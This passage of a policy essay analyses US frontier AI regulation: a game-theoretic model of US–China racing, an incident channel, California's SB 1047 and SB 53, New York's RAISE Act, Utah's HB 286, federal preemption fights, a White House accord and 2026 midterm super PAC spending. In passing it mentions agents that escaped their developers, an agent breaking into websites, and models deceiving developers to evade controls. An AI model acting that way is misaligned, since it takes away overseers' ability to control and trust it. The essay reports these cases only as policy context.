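|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 4 | 0 |
| America races | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual caution best, so they don't disagree about values. But being careful alone is the worst outcome. If America thinks the chance that China will be careful is *p*, caution scores 4*p* on average and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Caution is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be careful will therefore race, and if its rival reasons the same way, both will end up with 2 instead of 4.

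Persuading both governments that AI is more dangerous helps somewhat. If it raises the value of mutual caution from 4 to 6, each needs to be only 40 percent sure that the other will be cautious. Inspection also lowers the trust required, without changing anyone's view of AI. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too, the trust required falls to 40 percent. With a nine-in-ten chance, it falls to about 10 percent. The scores are invented, but they show why treaty supporters spend so much time on verification. One proposal is to monitor the large data centres that frontier training needs, which are harder to hide than software.

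The theory-heavy argument could, unexpectedly, remove a government's incentive to race. A government convinced that nobody could control superintelligence would see no value in any outcome where someone built it, so it would prefer caution however little it trusted its rival. The prudential argument can't do this, because "test dangerous products first" is compatible with a careful winner benefiting from the race. But the theory-heavy argument depends on the most disputed premise of all, that control will fail whoever is in charge, and a general who trusts his own engineers won't accept it. Even a government that did accept it would want to know what its rival was building.

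The incident channel is a small test of whether the two countries can manage their distrust. The specialists VOA interviewed had different ideas about what it should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to cover serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country could be enough to use the channel, which might mean officials have to call each other far more often.

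A government that warns its rival about an escaped agent may have to reveal what the agent can do, and the rival may suspect that the accident was really an attack. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

He also points out that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it can't warn other governments about incidents it doesn't know of. An American legislator who refuses to regulate until China agrees to do the same may therefore be making that agreement harder to reach.

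## Which arguments survived in actual bills

By December 2026 Congress had not required AI companies to report serious incidents, but California had, and a similar law in New York was to take effect in January 2027. In both states the sponsors first asked for more than they got. Comparing their arguments with the final texts shows which reasons legislators accepted and which demands the sponsors gave up.

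| Measure | Main demand | Supporters' case | Opponents' case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plan, shutdown switch, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Ordinary precaution and expert warnings | Speculative danger, harm to open models | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Common sense and public trust | Thin evidence, conflicting state rules | Governor signed it, without audits |
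| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety plan, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | Ordinary precaution | Conflicting state rules, lost innovation | Governor signed it after cuts |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Published safety and child-protection plans, incident reports | Openness and consumer protection | The White House called it "unfixable" | Died in the state Senate |
| Federal moratorium (2025) | No state AI rules for ten years | One national rulebook | Child safety and states' rights | Senate removed it, 99–1 |

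These measures differ in timing, cost, sponsors and lobbying as well as in argument, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one argument. The comparison can still rule out some simple explanations, such as the idea that SB 1047 failed because the governor thought the danger was imaginary.

### A veto from a governor who agreed

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against, including mass deaths from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training, a developer needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of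 critical harm, and from 2026 an outside auditor would check its compliance every year.

Supporters of SB 1047 used several kinds of argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, quotes Wiener's claim that above 10²⁶ operations it becomes "prudent and reasonable to test" a model before release. It also quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and letters of support from Hinton and Bengio. One of the bill's sponsoring groups was more worried that three companies controlled most of the cloud computing that AI needs. The supporters included AI safety groups, start-ups and a district council of ironworkers.

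The findings at the start of the bill are much narrower. They cite the risk that AI without proper human controls could help create weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, and they do not mention extinction. The fear that AI might act on its own appears in the definition of critical harm. This covers a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, so a legislator could vote for the definition without having any opinion about superintelligence.

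SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but accepted its main argument, writing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." He also disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, and thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

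Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large model that only answered shoppers' questions, but none to a smaller one that helped run a power grid. Supporters could reply that a model able to help design a virus has that ability whatever its owner uses it for today.

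A veto message contains the reasons a politician is willing to defend in public, which may not be the ones that decided the matter. Newsom's complaint about size can't have been decisive by itself, because he signed SB 53 a year later. That law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and concentrates even more on the largest developers, since it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. He may have minded a crude threshold less when the duties were lighter, which would be reasonable, since wrongly including a harmless model in a disclosure rule does little damage.

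### The opponents' best reasons

*The danger is speculative.* Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that SB 1047 made developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". A better version of this argument is that if a kind of disaster has never happened, nobody knows which tests would reveal it or which precautions would prevent it. The law might therefore impose a definite expense for protection that doesn't work.

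The committee's staff replied that leading scientists and company heads had publicly warned of the danger. This argument from authority supports taking the danger seriously but doesn't show that the bill's tests would detect it. A year later, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a more careful answer in their analysis of SB 53. They cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, which describes a dilemma: early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. This dilemma is a good reason to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reports, but a weaker reason to begin with a ban on releases.

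*Smaller developers and open models would suffer.* Wiener said only a handful of companies training the most expensive models would have new duties. But a start-up or university laboratory often depends on a model it didn't build. Some companies release open models, which anyone can download and modify and the company can't recall. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models didn't cause critical harm. A cautious company might have stopped releasing open models, which would have hurt thousands of small users who had no duties under the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom for giving "small entrepreneurs and academia" a chance to dominate instead of big technology companies, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

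Legislators had already addressed part of this objection. The April version of the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models, while the August version required this only for copies they controlled. It also would have treated anyone who spent more than $10 million and a great deal of computing power on modifying a model as the developer of the result. But the original developer remained partly responsible for cheaper modifications, which most users of open models would make.

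*State rules would conflict.* A coalition of industry associations argued that if every state defined hazardous capabilities differently, companies would have to test the same model several times for no gain in safety. The objection was strong in 2024 because there was a federal alternative. President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and a new federal institute was writing guidance. The coalition asked California to let the institute finish first. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, so opponents of SB 53 could no longer cite it.

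*The rules would be fixed too early.* The coalition predicted that the computing threshold would be obsolete within a year, because better methods let developers build a capable model with less computing power. SB 1047 addressed this by having a state agency update the threshold annually, though an opponent could fairly say that the agency would be guessing too. In 2026, Utah's bill and a bill in Congress still used 10²⁶ operations. The number's continued use shows that it is convenient, since it picks out a few rich companies, but not that models below it are safe.

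### The same argument for a smaller demand

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to work out how the state should regulate frontier AI. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, which had been a modest bill about whistleblowers and public computing.

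Under the new text, large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and can't punish employees who raise concerns.

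The policy changed between SB 1047 and SB 53, but the justification hardly did. Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that wrote companies' existing promises into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praised SB 53's "commonsense guardrails" and said the law would build public trust while encouraging innovation.

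| Objection | What SB 53 did about it | What remains of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is speculative | Companies explain how they manage the danger, but needn't prove a model safe | The paperwork is wasted if the danger never comes |
| Small developers and open models suffer | The heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and companies may still release models that others can modify | A large developer of open models still has to write plans and reports |
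| State rules conflict | Cities and counties can't add their own rules | Other states can |
| Rules are fixed too early | Officials recommend new definitions every year | Only the legislature can adopt them |

SB 53's clause on cities and counties covers any local rule since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to Plural's summary. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the yearly review of the threshold. SB 53 is less flexible on this point than SB 1047, which would have let an agency change the threshold directly.

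These changes reduce the harm done if the state is wrong, which is why a prudential argument is easier to accept when a bill requires less. They don't make the danger less speculative or the threshold more accurate.

Wiener weakened SB 53's enforcement to meet opposition, dropping independent audits and the attorney general's power to write further rules and raising the revenue threshold to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The fines are also lower than in SB 1047. Under that bill, a developer could have been fined 10 percent of its model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold.

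In practice, California adopted the "trust" part of "trust but verify" more fully than the "verify" part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants tougher rules, but its criticism is hard to answer.

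Some premises of the theory-heavy argument did better in SB 53, even though it is the weaker law. Its findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Companies must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Loss of control survived as a reason to monitor models, which a sceptic can accept much more easily than a reason to halt development.

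The legislature passed both SB 1047 and the lighter SB 53, but the governor signed only SB 53. The lighter bill wasn't noticeably more popular with legislators. The Senate passed a modest early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but approved the final one by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. That is almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. Parts of the industry also remained hostile and spent millions on a last attempt to stop SB 53, as GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported.

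The most obvious reason Newsom changed his answer is that SB 53 demanded less, but he also now had the expert report he had asked for, and Washington was further from passing a law of its own. In his signing statement, quoted in MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025), he presented SB 53 as "protecting our residents today while pressing the federal government to act". With one governor and two bills, we can't say how much each factor contributed.

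New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, which would have banned developers from releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording based on California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Hochul presented the match with California as an advantage because it gave the two states a common benchmark. This partly answers the complaint about conflicting rules, but it also means California's compromises now limit what New York's companies have to do.

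### Why laws on chatbots don't lead to laws on frontier models

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, which talk to people as a friend or partner would. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. Its supporters pointed to everyday harms, including the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

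SB 243, the chatbot law, regulates how a product treats its users, while SB 53 deals with what the underlying model can do and whether its developer can control it. A company could therefore comply with SB 243 and still release a frontier model without checking whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. Opponents of frontier regulation can offer laws like SB 243 as an alternative. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom noted that he had signed over a dozen bills in the previous month on "specific, known risks" from AI. Axios quoted a supporter of the veto who looked forward to working with him on "well-defined" subjects such as deepfakes and child safety. Such opponents may be sincere, since a legislature that can pass only a few AI laws in a year has good reason to start with harms that have already happened.

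Arguments about everyday harms don't guarantee success either. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangers. He shared the bill's aim but feared it would effectively ban minors from using such products. He had done the same with SB 1047 and SB 53, agreeing with the concern but vetoing the stricter bill and signing the milder one.

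Adding child protection to a Utah bill did not save its frontier AI provisions from White House opposition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google sales manager, proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan. They would also have needed a child-protection plan if children were likely to use their chatbots. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee approved the bill without dissent. The White House then told the Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill went no further.

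Fiefia doesn't seem to have suffered politically for HB 286. In June he defeated a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Many things affect a primary, so the result doesn't prove that Utah's Republicans wanted the bill, but it counts against the idea that defying the White House on AI ends a Republican's career. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

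In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. Supporters said that a company serving the whole country can't follow fifty sets of rules, and that delay would help China. Many opponents were also Republicans, including governors who wanted to keep their states' powers. Child-safety groups and musicians feared losing laws against harmful chatbots and imitations of singers' voices.

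Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some child-safety laws. She then abandoned it because she thought the exemption was too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

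The winning argument against the moratorium was that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting people when it offers no protection of its own. Accepting it didn't require any belief about superintelligence, and its success left California able to pass SB 53 three months later. In this case, an argument about everyday harms helped frontier regulation because the moratorium threatened both everyday-harm laws and frontier AI laws.

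Supporters of pre-emption seem to have learned from this, and have since tried to separate child-safety rules from other state AI laws. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told officials to draft a national law that would leave state child-safety rules in place. It also set up a group of government lawyers to challenge other state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

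But legal threats may have an effect even without a court ruling. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it in 2026, and the state replaced it before a judge ruled, with a milder law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. Legislators had other reasons to revise the law, which businesses had complained about from the start, so the lawsuits may only have sped up its replacement.

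Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would block state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state rules. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI," which turns the complaint about fixing rules too early against pre-emption.

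Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It applied to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on them to be open about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Those duties were the core of HB 286 and are most of what SB 53 covers. The bill left states free to protect minors, so a legislator who cared only about children's use of chatbots could now vote to block state frontier laws without giving up those protections.

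The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single AI rulebook, estimates that pre-empting state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the calculation rests on CCIA's own assumptions. If pre-emption sped up adoption by half as much as CCIA assumes, and tax revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about $320 billion. If state laws made people trust AI enough to use it more, pre-emption could hurt the budget.

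CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a stronger case without the number. At a panel on 1 December, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he noted that some laws require companies to check users' ages and also restrict the collection of the personal information they would need for the check. A large company can pay lawyers to work out how to comply, but a small one may have to leave the state. This is a real problem, but it comes from online-safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave rules protecting minors to the states. Pre-empting only frontier rules would therefore do little to solve it.

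Frontier rules conflict less, since New York copied California and only a few companies are large enough to have duties under either law. Competence is a better argument for a national frontier law. A federal agency can hire people with security clearances to assess whether a model could help build a weapon, which most states can't. Fiefia accepts some of this, and would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

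In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing, an approach lawyers call floor pre-emption. Her outline also strengthened the rules on developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that companies would face disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. This concern, which comes from the theory about runaway self-improvement, had now reached a bill in Congress. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

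A federal floor would give industry little of what it wanted, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law that requires fewer audits but faster incident reports is more protective than the federal one.

### A promise instead of a law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

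The accord shows that a president and AI companies can agree on caution without producing a law. The president wanted no restraints on AI, and the companies had spent the summer dealing with escaped agents, but they could all accept that someone outside a company should check its work. California's legislators had dropped that requirement from SB 53 a year earlier, and the accord brought it back only as a promise that any company could break.

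Voluntary promises can help the case for a law. In 2024 the staff analysing SB 1047 observed that seven companies had already promised the White House to let outsiders test their models, so the bill asked for little that they hadn't accepted. A supporter can now say the same about audits. But an opponent can say that a law is unnecessary because the companies are already doing what it would require. Which argument wins probably depends on whether the companies keep their promises, and legislators may not find out without a right to inspect the audits.

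### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their critics paid for opposing campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main networks.

| Network | What it wants | Spending | Candidates for Congress | Elected |
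|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Public First backed fewer candidates, in harder contests. Because Anthropic is one of its funders, Public First is not simply a citizens' movement, and an opponent can argue that a leading AI company is paying for rules that its smaller competitors will find harder to meet.

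The networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. His loss may have discouraged other legislators from writing frontier AI laws, but it is weak evidence that voters disliked his law, because some of the advertisements attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and the company's work for immigration authorities instead of his views on AI.

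OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of the company's employees objected. By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarises the analysis in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

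One exception was South Carolina, where groups on the industry's side spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The other side's successes included House wins for Wiener and for Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

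These results are weak evidence of support for regulating frontier AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) both describe a backlash against the industry, but the issue winning candidates used was mostly data centres, which voters can oppose without caring about frontier models. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Democrats also did well almost everywhere in 2026, including in races where AI hardly came up.

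A few politicians connected everyday grievances with human extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers while warning" that their own AI could end humanity. He used the executives' warning, which many voters distrust, as evidence against them, so a listener can be angry about the bunkers without deciding whether the warning is true.

Campaign spending also did not reliably win candidates' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Candidates seem to have noticed what voters wanted, even as they accepted the industry's help.

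But the industry can stop a federal law without persuading a majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, and Democrats will have 56. Even if they all supported Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, they would need four Republicans. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, where Democrats have about 259. The Republicans whose votes they need may well agree that AI companies should report their accidents, and still ask for full pre-emption of state laws in return.
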